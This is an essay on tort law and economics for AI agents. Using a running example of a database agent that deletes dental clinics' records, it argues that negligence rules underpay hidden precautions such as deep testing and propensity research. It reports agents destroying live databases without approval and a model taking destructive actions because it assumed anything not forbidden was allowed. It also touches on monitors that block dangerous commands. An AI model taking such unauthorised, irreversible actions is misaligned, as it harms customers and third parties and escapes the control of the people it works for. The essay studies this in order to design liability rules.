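# Hidden Precautions and Safety Research under Negligence and Strict Liability for AI Agents

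## The two liability rules and the precautions an agent maker can take

Tort law determines when someone who causes harm must compensate the person harmed. Its two main liability rules are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it failed to take due care, the level of precaution that a court requires. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives, as the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory.

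A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and economists compare liability rules largely by how strong a reason each gives. For companies that make AI agents, the comparison depends on proof, because a court can check some of their precautions after an accident but can hardly check others. Does either rule give these companies a reason to take the precautions that a court cannot check? In particular, does either reward alignment work (making an AI system behave as its makers and users intend) beyond industry custom, the precautions that companies in the trade ordinarily take?

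### AI agents and a running example

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or making purchases, with little step-by-step human direction. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts agents with language models that only produce content on request. A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent plans and carries out the task with tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. One of the paper's examples is Operator, released by OpenAI in January 2025, which ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking in a browser. An agent can finish a bad action before anyone has looked at it, whereas a person usually sees a chatbot's bad answer before it does damage.

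Suppose a company sells an agent that administers business databases by applying updates, clearing out old records and repairing errors. One customer is a software firm that keeps the appointment books of dental clinics. The agent deletes the live records. This harms both the software firm and the clinics, which never bought the agent and may not know it exists. The agent maker is the company that developed the agent or the model inside it. The clinics are the third parties whose loss this example is about.

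Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses. Farrant (2026), in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology*, reports that a coding agent working on a routine task wiped the firm's database without human approval, and that an outage of more than 30 hours followed. The deletion took nine seconds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the interface of Railway, the firm's cloud provider, then erased the backups, and the lost data was also essential to the rental businesses. The founder later reported that Railway had recovered the data.

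At least four companies contributed to that accident: PocketOS, Railway, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and Anthropic, whose model Cursor was running. The running example has only one agent maker and one customer. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, simplifies in the same way, treating everyone further up the supply chain as a single "developer". He also explains why third parties deserve separate treatment. A business that chooses to use an agent can limit its reliance on it, but a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car had no such choice. Leaving the loss on the cyclist gives nobody a useful incentive. The clinics are nearly in the cyclist's position, although a prudent clinic might keep its own copy of the appointment book. The example ignores that possibility and assumes that only the agent maker can prevent the accident.

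### Negligence and the Hand formula

Courts and economists often express due care with a formula from a case about a barge. On January 4, 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

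In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the duty to take precautions depended on three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happened (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An injurer who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L, the expected harm that the precaution would prevent. Hand did not put figures on any of the three. He reasoned that it was fair to require an attendant aboard the barge during the working hours of daylight, because the wartime harbour was crowded and crews were constantly moving barges. The court reduced what the barge's owner could recover for the sinking. Hand left open whether someone had to be aboard at night, adding that harbour custom might settle it.

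Invented figures for the database agent illustrate the formula. Destroying the clinics' data would cost them $2 million. A confirmation step, in which the agent must ask a person before it deletes anything, lowers the annual chance of this from 3 percent to 1 percent for each customer. The step therefore reduces expected harm by 2 percent of $2 million, or $40,000 a year. If it costs $15,000 a year in engineering and delay, a court that applies the Hand formula will treat it as part of due care. If it costs $60,000, the agent maker can leave it out without being negligent. The court compares the cost of the extra precaution with the *reduction* in expected harm, so the remaining 1 percent risk does not make the company negligent unless some further precaution would reduce expected harm by more than it costs.

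*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) also notes that American courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. An agent maker that skips a test all its rivals run is therefore in a weak position. The position of a maker that runs a test nobody else runs is less clear, and much of the later argument concerns such a company.

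### Strict liability, care and activity level

A court applying negligence must determine the right level of care, the level the injurer actually took, and the size of the harm. Shavell points out that, of these three, a court applying strict liability needs to determine only the size of the harm. Under either rule, the court must also find that the defendant caused the harm. In the standard economic model, if courts had all the information they needed, both rules would lead the injurer to take every precaution that is worth its cost.

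The two rules differ in how they affect activity level, which is how much of an activity people do. Care is how they do it. For a motorist, care includes speed and attention, while activity level is the number of miles driven. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that a careful motorist under negligence has no reason to consider the accidents that careful driving still causes, and so will drive even for trivial reasons. Under strict liability, the motorist pays for those accidents and drives only when the trip is worth the risk it imposes on pedestrians.

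Businesses reach the same result through prices. Shavell's example is a taxi trade in which competition holds fares down to cost. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers pay no damages, so fares don't include the cost of injuries to pedestrians, and passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of those injuries and demand falls. In the database example, an agent maker that has installed the confirmation step still imposes an expected loss of $20,000 a year (1 percent of $2 million) on the clinics behind each customer. Under negligence, it pays for none of this loss, even if it signs up a thousand such customers. Under strict liability, it must add $20,000 to the yearly price, and firms that value the agent at only slightly more than the old price won't buy it.

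It is uncertain whether strict liability could apply to AI agents under existing law. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) explains that courts generally require an activity to be both dangerous and uncommon, and he objects to the second requirement. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing the most capable AI systems could conceivably qualify, since only a few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But they add that courts are reluctant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous, and that courts typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground once a dangerous object has left its control. An agent that a customer runs on its own database may well count as having left its maker's control.

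### Where product liability sits

Product liability, the law on harm from defective products, is called strict, but in practice it mixes strict liability with negligence. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American law, endorsed a rule that made sellers of dangerously defective products liable even if they had taken all possible care. The typical case then was a manufacturing defect, such as a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, lists the reasons courts gave for strict liability. One was that an injured customer would struggle to show where a factory had failed to take care, and a similar problem arises with AI agents.

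Strict liability did not carry over to design. The Institute's 1998 text, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints, keeps liability "even though all possible care was exercised" for products that depart from their intended design. A plaintiff who claims that the design itself was defective must point to a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Many courts have not adopted a test this demanding, but Sharkey reports that most weigh a design's risks against its benefits in some form, which is close to the Hand formula. They judge failures to warn by what was reasonable.

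Most claims about an agent's behaviour would probably concern design, because every copy of a model is the same and shares any harmful tendency, unlike a crack in one bottle. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that a design claim can resemble a negligence inquiry. Herbosch proposes that courts could avoid this by classing inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would bring back strict liability. A court would first have to decide whether software is a "product" at all. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on this question, and the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object.

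### Four kinds of safety work

A confirmation step is a feature of the finished agent, but much of the work that makes an agent safe happens earlier or where the customer can't see it. Four kinds of such work come up repeatedly below.

**Testing depth** is how many situations a maker tries, how varied they are, and how long it looks for failures. In its system card (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks) for the coding model *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI warns that plain instructions such as "clean the folder" can conceal commands that destroy data. The maker of the database agent could test twenty phrasings of that kind on a toy database, or twenty thousand on realistic copies of working databases.

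**Propensity research** studies what a model tends to do of its own accord, as opposed to what it is able to do. For example, any database agent can delete a table, and propensity research would measure how often it does so when nobody wanted it to. OpenAI measured something similar for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), the company found destructive behaviour in 0.019 percent of internal simulations, compared with 0.003 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.5. It attributed the newer model's figure to a tendency to assume that it was allowed to do anything its instructions did not expressly forbid.

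**Monitoring** means watching an agent at work and stopping or flagging dangerous actions. OpenAI's coding tool Codex includes a detector for dangerous commands, which Vaughan describes as one of several layers of defence. In the running example, a monitor would sit between the agent and the database and hold back any command that would erase a large share of the records.

**Behavioural robustness** is how far an agent keeps behaving as intended in situations unlike those in which its maker trained and tested it. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that failed in this way. It mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. Smaller differences can matter too. Gabison and Xian cite research, mostly from 2023 and 2024, when models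 were much weaker, in which language models behaved differently when researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning or added distracting context.

### What a court can see and what it can judge

Witnesses could establish that the bargee was not on board, and a judge could form a view of what it would have cost to keep him there. Similarly, the agent's records show whether it asked for confirmation before deleting, and an expert can estimate both the cost of asking and the accidents that asking would prevent. A *verifiable precaution* is one whose presence and adequacy can both be proved in this way.

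A court can sometimes see a precaution but have no way to judge whether the agent maker took enough of it. Suppose the agent maker produces logs of 10,000 independent simulated sessions, none of which ended in a destructive action. If the true rate of destructive actions is 0.003 percent per session, this result would occur about 74 percent of the time. If the rate is 0.019 percent, about six times as high, it would still occur about 15 percent of the time. The clean log is therefore weak evidence of a low rate, and the court would have to decide whether due care required 100,000 sessions, a million, or different sessions altogether. To decide this with the Hand formula, it would need to know how much harm the additional testing would have prevented, which the agent maker itself may not have known.

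In other cases the court cannot see the precaution at all. For example, one researcher might notice that the agent sometimes ignores the label that marks a database as live, and spend a month finding out why. Another might notice this too, but rerun the test until it passes and move on. Both may leave a file that records a passed test. Shavell's everyday example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror.

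A *hidden precaution* here means one that lowers risk but whose presence or adequacy nobody can prove to a court. Examples include both the month of unrecorded research and the log that no judge can evaluate. Economists call this unobservable care. A single piece of safety work can have a verifiable part and a hidden part. For example, a plaintiff can easily show that an agent had no monitor, but will have far more trouble showing that the maker tuned an existing monitor carelessly.

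Customers may be no better able than courts to judge an agent maker's precautions. Shavell's 1980 article considers restaurants that are not liable for food poisoning, where diners know the average risk across restaurants but not the risk at any particular one. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, so no restaurant spends more. A firm choosing between database agents has much the same problem if it cannot tell which maker tested more deeply, and the clinics buy nothing from the agent maker.

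Shavell's survey makes the central claim in a brief comment on the basic model: a court cannot include in its standard of due care a component of care that it cannot observe, so an injurer will choose that component correctly under strict liability but not under negligence.

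## The economic model: why negligence can leave hidden precautions unpaid

Shavell made this point before his survey, at the end of a 1980 article that compared the two rules mainly by their effect on activity level. He noted that the argument applies more broadly, because an injurer under negligence will tend to choose badly on any matter that courts leave out when they decide whether the injurer was careful. For example, a firm will do too little research into safety technology if the standard of due care doesn't depend on how much research it does. Shavell cited the 1977 edition of Richard Posner's textbook on the economics of law for that example.

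Shavell (2002) writes in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that courts are likely to find a firm's care harder to observe and judge than that of, say, a householder who fails to clear ice from a pavement. Evidence about a firm may be highly technical, specific to one production process, or many years old. On matters for which courts have little or no evidence, he writes, firms "may do little or nothing to reduce risk".

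### Two precautions, one of them hidden

The reasoning is easiest to follow in Shavell's basic model with care split into two parts. A firm can spend x dollars a year on a verifiable precaution and y dollars a year on a hidden one. The probability of an accident in that year is p(x, y), which falls as the firm spends more on either precaution. An accident causes harm H. The total cost to society is what the firm spends plus the harm it can expect to cause:

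x + y + p(x, y)H

Society does best when this sum is as small as possible. At that point, the last dollar spent on each precaution prevents a dollar of expected harm, and any further dollar would prevent less.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for both precautions and for the harm if there is an accident. Its expected cost is therefore x + y + p(x, y)H, the same as society's. By minimising its own cost, the firm chooses the right amount of both precautions, and no court has to examine either. This assumes that the firm can pay H and that victims recover all of it.

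Under negligence, suppose that courts require the firm to spend at least s on the verifiable precaution. They require nothing of y, because they cannot check it. The firm's expected cost is now:

- x + y, if x is at least s
- x + y + p(x, y)H, if x is less than s

A firm that meets the standard pays no damages, so it gains nothing by spending on y or by spending more than s on x. It therefore spends exactly s on the verifiable precaution, x, and nothing on the hidden one, y. It prefers this to being negligent as long as s is less than the lowest total of precaution spending plus damages it could reach by falling short of the standard.

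An agent maker does some testing for its own reasons, since customers abandon an agent that keeps failing in ways they notice. In the model, y stands for the further testing that would benefit only third parties such as the clinics, so "nothing" means none of this further testing.

The model also assumes that courts judge x and ignore y. Anderson objects that the economic analysis of tort law has never satisfactorily explained which of the many inputs to an accident a court should consider, and that its recommendations are therefore indeterminate. This objection matters for AI agents because a precaution moves from y to x whenever someone finds a way to prove it in court.

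### The example in numbers

Suppose a fault shared by every copy of the database agent could destroy the records of thousands of clinics at once, causing $100 million in harm. Without precautions, the probability of this happening in a given year is 10 percent. The agent maker can install a confirmation step, a verifiable precaution that costs $1 million, and can test the agent deeply, a hidden precaution that costs $2 million. Either precaution alone lowers the probability to 6 percent, and both together lower it to 2 percent. The table gives the results in millions of dollars a year.

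| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Total social cost (also the maker's cost under strict liability) | Maker's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmation step alone | 1 | 6% | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Deep testing alone | 2 | 6% | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 3 | 2% | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Under strict liability, the maker's cheapest choice is to take both precautions, which costs it $5 million. Under negligence, its cheapest choice is to take only the confirmation step, which costs it $1 million. The total cost to society is then $7 million instead of $5 million, and the clinics bear $6 million of that as uncompensated expected harm.

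The court in this example applies the Hand formula correctly. The confirmation step costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of expected harm whether or not the maker has tested, so the formula requires it, and the maker complies. Deep testing would cost $2 million and would also prevent $4 million of harm. The maker skips it because the maker would pay the whole cost while the clinics received the whole benefit.

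A court that understands this can partly compensate by requiring more of the precautions it can observe. Shavell's 1980 article shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, courts that cannot control activity level should set the standard of care higher than they otherwise would. The same reasoning applies to hidden testing. Suppose a compulsory waiting period before any large deletion costs $3 million a year and catches the same faults that deep testing would have removed. The waiting period is useless if the maker has tested, but if the maker has installed only the confirmation step, it lowers the probability of harm from 6 percent to 2 percent and so reduces expected harm by $4 million. A court that expects makers not to test should therefore require the waiting period. This reduces the total cost from $7 million to $6 million, which is still $1 million more than if the maker had tested.

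A court can also demand so much care that a firm prefers to break the rule. Shavell points out that such a firm is in effect strictly liable, so it takes the right amount of care. If courts required a human reviewer for every action the agent takes, at $6 million a year, the maker would do better to ignore the requirement. It would instead spend $3 million on the confirmation step and deep testing, which is the hidden precaution, and expect to pay $2 million in damages.

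### Careful firms that still have to pay

In the basic model, every firm meets the standard, so courts never find anyone negligent. Shavell gives several reasons why real courts do. A court may misjudge what a firm did or what it should have done, and a firm cannot fully control its employees. A careful firm therefore expects to pay for some of the accidents it causes. Shavell describes this as an element of strict liability within the negligence rule.

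Let q be the probability that a court holds the agent maker liable after an accident even though the maker had installed the confirmation step. With the step alone, the maker's expected cost in millions of dollars is 1 + 6q. If it also tests deeply, its expected cost is 3 + 2q. Testing therefore lowers the maker's expected cost only when q exceeds 50 percent. It would raise that cost from $2.5 million to $3.5 million if q were 25 percent, but lower it from $5.5 million to $4.5 million if q were 75 percent. Under strict liability, q is 100 percent.

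The threshold is 50 percent because deep testing costs half as much as the harm it prevents. In general, a hidden precaution pays for itself once q exceeds its cost divided by the expected harm it prevents. If deep testing had the same effect but cost only $400,000, a q of just over 10 percent would be enough. If it cost $3.6 million, it would still prevent more harm than it cost, but q would need to exceed 90 percent. Error-prone courts therefore reward only the hidden precautions that prevent much more harm than they cost.

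Both trials and settlements contribute to q. If a careful maker routinely settles claims for 30 percent of the harm, its q is effectively 30 percent. There is little basis yet for estimating q for agent makers. American courts have begun only in the last few years to decide the first large group of tort suits about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's agents, as Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

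### Why uncertain standards favour visible care

A firm often has to choose its precautions before it knows how strict a court will be. Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, that this uncertainty can lead firms to take too little care or too much. They published the analysis in a journal the following year.

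Their result is simple when written in terms of visible care alone. The more a firm spends on x, the less likely a court is to hold it liable, so q falls as x rises. The firm minimises x + q(x)p(x)H. At the socially best level of care, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. The firm would have paid only a fraction q of that harm, so it loses 1 − q on the dollar, which gives it a reason to take less care. But the extra dollar also lowers the probability that a court will hold the firm liable if an accident still happens. If that probability falls by d, the firm saves another d × p(x)H. The firm will take more than the best level of care if d × p(x)H is greater than 1 − q, and less if it is smaller.

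Shavell illustrates the tendency to take excessive care with a loss of 100 that happens with a probability of 15 percent if an injurer takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 percent. High care costs 5 and lowers it only to 9 percent. Moderate care is best for society because care and expected losses total 13, compared with 14 for high care. Suppose, however, that courts see an injurer's care as one level too low in a third of cases and two levels too low in 5 percent, and make mistakes in the other direction equally often. An injurer then expects to spend 6.3 on care and damages with moderate care, but only 5.45 with high care. The injurer therefore takes high care to reduce the chance of being mistakenly found negligent.

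None of this encourages hidden care. The court cannot see spending on y, so that spending cannot make the firm look better in court. This means d is zero and only the loss of 1 − q remains. A firm that can vary its testing in small amounts will therefore stop testing too soon whenever q is below 100 percent. The example doesn't show this because it lets the firm do only all of the deep testing or none.

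Uncertainty can thus lead the same firm to take too much visible care and too little hidden care. Shavell describes a doctor who fears that a court will not believe he listened carefully to a patient's heart. The doctor may order a redundant electrocardiogram because it leaves a record. Similarly, an agent maker might add so many confirmation prompts that users approve them without reading them, but keep its testing budget the same.

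Higher damages would not correct both errors. If q is 25 percent, quadrupling damages would give the maker in the example the full incentive to test. But Calfee and Craswell show that multiplying full damages by one over the probability of liability generally sets them too high for care that courts can see, so the maker would overspend on visible precautions.

### Evidence that hints at hidden care

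The calculations so far use the same q whether or not the maker tested. In a real lawsuit, an engineer's testimony, internal messages or the crudeness of the failure might give the court some indication of whether it did. Suppose that courts hold a maker with a confirmation step liable after 40 percent of accidents if it did not test deeply, and after 10 percent if it did. The step alone costs the maker 1 + (6 × 0.4), or $3.4 million. Both precautions cost 3 + (2 × 0.1), or $3.2 million. Testing therefore saves the maker money, even though neither probability reaches 50 percent. A court can reward hidden care without measuring it accurately if the evidence tends to look better for firms that took it.

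Makers may also avoid testing because it creates records, and a plaintiff can use a record of a fault that the maker noticed but failed to fix. If testing raised the probability of liability, q, from 60 percent to 90 percent, the maker's cost would be $4.6 million without testing and $4.8 million with it, so the maker would not test. It would have tested if q had stayed at 60 percent. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage the companies developing the most advanced AI from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks.

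Legal scholars disagree about what to do when proof is this difficult. Gabison and Xian report that many favour strict liability for AI failures because the systems are opaque. Ramakrishnan defends negligence but would add a "malfunction doctrine", which would let a plaintiff take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance or its behaviour closely resembled a crime or a deliberate wrong. The doctrine would arguably cover an agent that erased live patient appointments.

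In the model, this doctrine would raise q for the accidents it covered. If juries held careful makers liable in more than half of such cases, the maker in the example would test. The effect could be stronger if makers could defend themselves with evidence of their testing and juries could distinguish thorough testing from testing done for show. Testing would then reduce both the number of accidents and the chance of losing in court.

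### Damages limited to the harm that negligence caused

The basic model assumes that a negligent firm pays for every accident. Its liability therefore jumps when it falls below the standard. The maker in the example saves $1 million by dropping the confirmation step but then faces $10 million in expected damages. Kahan (1989) disputed the model's assumption in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*. A negligent defendant owes damages only for harm that its negligence caused, so it pays nothing if the accident would have happened even with the missing precaution. In Kahan's model, a firm that falls slightly short of the standard therefore expects to pay only slightly more than one that meets it. Mark Grady made a similar objection on different grounds.

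This limit makes little difference to whether a maker installs the confirmation step. A maker without the step pays only for the accidents the step would have prevented, which amount to $4 million a year, so it still prefers to install the step for $1 million.

The limit matters more for testing. A maker might lack the step because of a management error. If it had to pay for every accident, deep testing would lower its cost from $10 million to $8 million, so it would test. If it pays only for the harm its negligence caused, testing raises its cost from $4 million to $6 million, so even a negligent maker has no reason to take this hidden precaution. Testing does not reduce the damages because the missing step would have prevented four accidents in every hundred years of operation whether or not the maker had tested.

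The limit also weakens the incentive from mistaken findings of negligence. Suppose a court wrongly decides that the maker's confirmation step was badly designed. The clinics must still show that a better step would have prevented the deletion. If a better step would have prevented only half the accidents that deep testing would prevent, testing saves the maker $2q million instead of $4q million. Testing costs $2 million, so the maker breaks even only if q is 100 percent.

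Calfee and Craswell reach a similar conclusion about care in general. When damages cover only the harm added by a firm's shortfall in care, uncertain standards lead firms to take too little care and never too much, because a firm that falls slightly short owes so little that a safety margin is not worth paying for. They add that courts sometimes make a negligent defendant pay for all the resulting accidents when the effect of its negligence can only be stated as a probability. Detailed agent logs might therefore give makers less reason to take precautions that courts cannot see, because if an expert could replay an accident with the missing precaution added, courts could limit damages more exactly.

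### Hidden care by customers and victims

Strict liability can weaken the victim's incentive to take hidden precautions, just as negligence can weaken the injurer's. It usually comes with a defence of contributory negligence, which frees the injurer from liability if the victim was careless. A victim who meets the court's standard of care can recover the whole loss, and so has no reason to take precautions that the court cannot check. Under negligence, the same victim bears the loss whenever the injurer was careful, and so has a reason to take those precautions. Shavell concludes that the choice between the rules depends partly on whether the injurer's or the victim's hidden precautions matter more.

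He compares microwave ovens with commercial freezers. He supposes that microwave users know little about any radiation risk and can do little about it, and that courts would struggle to judge what other designs were possible. Strict liability is therefore the better rule for microwaves. He supposes that businesses buying freezers understand the risk of a breakdown, and that manufacturers can do little more to reduce it. Courts would find it hard to tell whether a buyer had maintained the freezer properly, and would not consider how much valuable food the buyer kept in it. Negligence is therefore the better rule for freezers, because it leaves buyers with a reason to maintain them and not to overfill them.

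The database agent resembles the microwave oven for the clinics, which can do little to protect themselves. It is more like the freezer for the software firm that bought it, because the firm decides how much access to give the agent and how often to make backups, and its staff decide whether to read a confirmation prompt before approving it. A court can check the backups but can hardly tell how carefully someone read a prompt. If the agent maker had to repay all of the software firm's own losses, the firm would have less reason to make its staff read prompts carefully. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for the clinics' losses than for the firm's.

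## The economic model: when strict liability also fails to pay for hidden precautions

Under strict liability, the agent maker has a reason to test only because it expects to pay for the harm that testing would prevent. In the calculations for the database agent, the maker paid for all of that harm. Suppose instead that it pays for only a share, s, because some clinics never sue and others settle for less than they lost.

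If victims recover a share s of their losses, the maker's expected cost under strict liability, in millions of dollars, is 1 + 6s with the confirmation step alone and 3 + 2s if it also tests deeply. Testing saves the maker money only when s exceeds 50 percent, the same threshold that applied under negligence to q, the probability that a court holds a careful maker liable. When both problems arise under negligence, the maker bears a share of the harm equal to q times s. For example, if courts hold careful makers liable after 80 percent of accidents and victims recover 60 percent of their losses, the maker bears 48 percent of the harm and doesn't test deeply. Under strict liability, it would bear 60 percent and would test deeply.

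If s is low enough, the maker drops the confirmation step too. The table assumes that courts applying negligence never hold a careful maker liable, and that a careless maker owes damages for every accident.

| Share of harm the maker pays for (s) | Precautions under strict liability | Precautions under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | None | None |
| 10% to 25% | None | Confirmation step |
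| 25% to 50% | Confirmation step | Confirmation step |
| Above 50% | Confirmation step and deep testing | Confirmation step |

Negligence leads the maker to take the step at lower values of s than strict liability does. Under negligence, a maker that takes the step owes no damages, so it saves 10s, compared with only 4s under strict liability. This advantage disappears if, as Kahan argued, a negligent maker owes damages only for the accidents that the missing step would have prevented. The step then saves 4s under either rule, and the maker skips it once s falls below 25 percent.

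### Why agent makers may pay for only part of the harm

Ramakrishnan notes that when a criminal carries out a cyberattack with an open model, which anyone can download and run, the victims will often struggle to prove which model the attacker used. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can log what users do with it, which leaves more evidence. A maker can therefore reduce its liability by releasing its model openly, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, it must weigh this benefit against the chance that a court will find the release itself careless. It doesn't face that risk under strict liability, which doesn't depend on whether the maker was careless.

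Some losses go uncompensated even when their cause is clear. Courts often refuse damages for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. The clinics would lose fees and staff time, and their claims might depend on whether a court regarded the deleted records as property. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives a more remote example, in which a company publishes a powerful model and a rival hurries in response and causes an accident. No court would hold the first company liable. Damages for deaths also tend to be too low because they leave out what life was worth to the person who died, as Weil explained to Filan in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

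Contracts can reduce the maker's share further. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) would give developers and users wide freedom to waive or divide liability between themselves, but not for harm to third parties, who have no contract to negotiate. A waiver in the database agent's terms of sale would therefore bar claims for the software firm's own losses but not the clinics' claims. But the firm might also promise to reimburse the maker for any damages paid to the clinics. The clinics would then recover in full, while the maker would bear none of the loss and have no reason to test on their behalf.

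Customers often contribute to accidents. In some American states, a victim can collect from each defendant only its share of the damages. In others, the victim can collect everything from one defendant, which can then seek contributions from the rest. Suppose a court assigned 60 percent of the loss to the software firm because it had given the agent access to its backups. If the firm could pay, the maker would end up bearing 40 percent of the loss under either rule, which is too little to give it a reason to test.

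These reductions multiply. If victims can trace 80 percent of the harm to the agent, the law compensates 80 percent of that, and the maker bears 75 percent of the compensation, then s is 48 percent. The maker's decision to test depends on the share it would pay of the harm that testing would prevent, which can differ from its average share across all accidents. If deep testing mainly finds faults that corrupt records slowly, and victims rarely trace such damage to its source, that share will be lower than the average.

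Courts could correct for a known shortfall by raising damages. If makers pay for 40 percent of the harm they cause, multiplying awards by 2.5 restores the full incentive to test. Under strict liability, raising damages does not cause the excessive visible care that Calfee and Craswell found under negligence, because visible care cannot improve a maker's chances in court once an accident has happened. But a multiplier works only if the maker has enough money to pay the larger award.

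### Makers that cannot pay

An injurer that cannot pay the full damages it owes is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) observes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and care then rises gradually with assets. Under negligence, care jumps to the required level once assets reach a threshold that is lower than the harm. The table for the database agent shows the same pattern. A maker with $20 million can pay at most 20 percent of a $100 million loss, and it would install the confirmation step under negligence but not under strict liability.

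Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue against strict liability for the largest AI risks. In his example, a developer with assets of $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The developer can choose among safety regimes that cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. The table adds the expected costs implied by his figures, in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm | Total social cost | Developer's cost under strict liability |
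|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society by a wide margin. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, because it can lose at most $5 billion and so counts only a fortieth of the harm. Under negligence, if courts require the advanced regime, the developer complies, because compliance costs $50 million, while the cheapest negligent option, the basic regime, has an expected total cost of $60 million. To this extent, the example supports Ramakrishnan.

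His figures don't support his further claim that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. If courts require that regime, the developer must choose between spending $200 million and expecting to lose $60 million, so it breaks the rule and runs the basic regime, just as under strict liability. Yet the Hand formula requires the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm. A court that applied the formula correctly would therefore get less safety from this developer than a court that required only the advanced regime.

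*Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez 2003) proves a general version of this result. A court that wants as much care as possible from an injurer with limited assets should set the highest standard that costs the injurer no more to obey than to violate. In one of the paper's numerical examples, courts can enforce the ideal standard only if the injurer's assets exceed about 37 percent of the harm. For poorer injurers, a more lenient standard produces more care. But a standard low enough for a developer with $5 billion is too low for a much richer one. Under strict liability, a developer with more than $37.5 billion would choose the comprehensive regime without a court having to specify it.

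Ramakrishnan suggests that even a modest improvement in the odds of escaping liability would be a significant incentive, given the stakes, but in his example the improvement has to be large. If courts were certain to hold the developer liable with the basic regime, the advanced regime would be worth its cost to the developer only if it lowered the probability of liability below 40 percent.

The example also assumes that a court can tell the three regimes apart. Suppose instead that it can verify only the basic regime, because the other two add deeper testing whose absence no plaintiff could prove. Negligence then leads the developer to adopt only the basic regime, whatever its assets. Strict liability does no better when the developer has $5 billion in assets, but it induces the advanced regime once assets exceed $8 billion. Insolvency can therefore eliminate strict liability's advantage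 for hidden precautions, but it doesn't give negligence an advantage unless evidence of those precautions reaches the court. Ramakrishnan himself accepts that strict product liability might give stronger incentives for precaution where insolvency is not a concern.

His case is stronger for precautions that limit the size of an accident. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 percent risk of disaster. A disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage under the first release and $5 trillion under the second, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to prefer the smaller disaster, since either would bankrupt it. Under negligence, it might escape liability by choosing the safer release. An agent maker can limit the size of an accident by giving each update to a few customers first, which a court could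 easily verify. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find that when care affects the size of the harm, the best policy may be to ban judgment-proof injurers from the activity.

Escaping a lawsuit affects a maker's incentives differently from being unable to pay. A maker that victims sue only half the time still gains from making accidents less severe, but a maker facing a loss far beyond its assets does not. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan draw this distinction in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* and dispute the usual view that negligence handles both problems better than strict liability.

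Shavell's result also depends on the assumption that care takes effort rather than money, and so leaves the injurer's assets intact. If care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so the risk of bankruptcy effectively makes care cheaper. In Ramakrishnan's example, that risk is so small that allowing for this effect reduces the developer's cost under the advanced regime by only $250,000.

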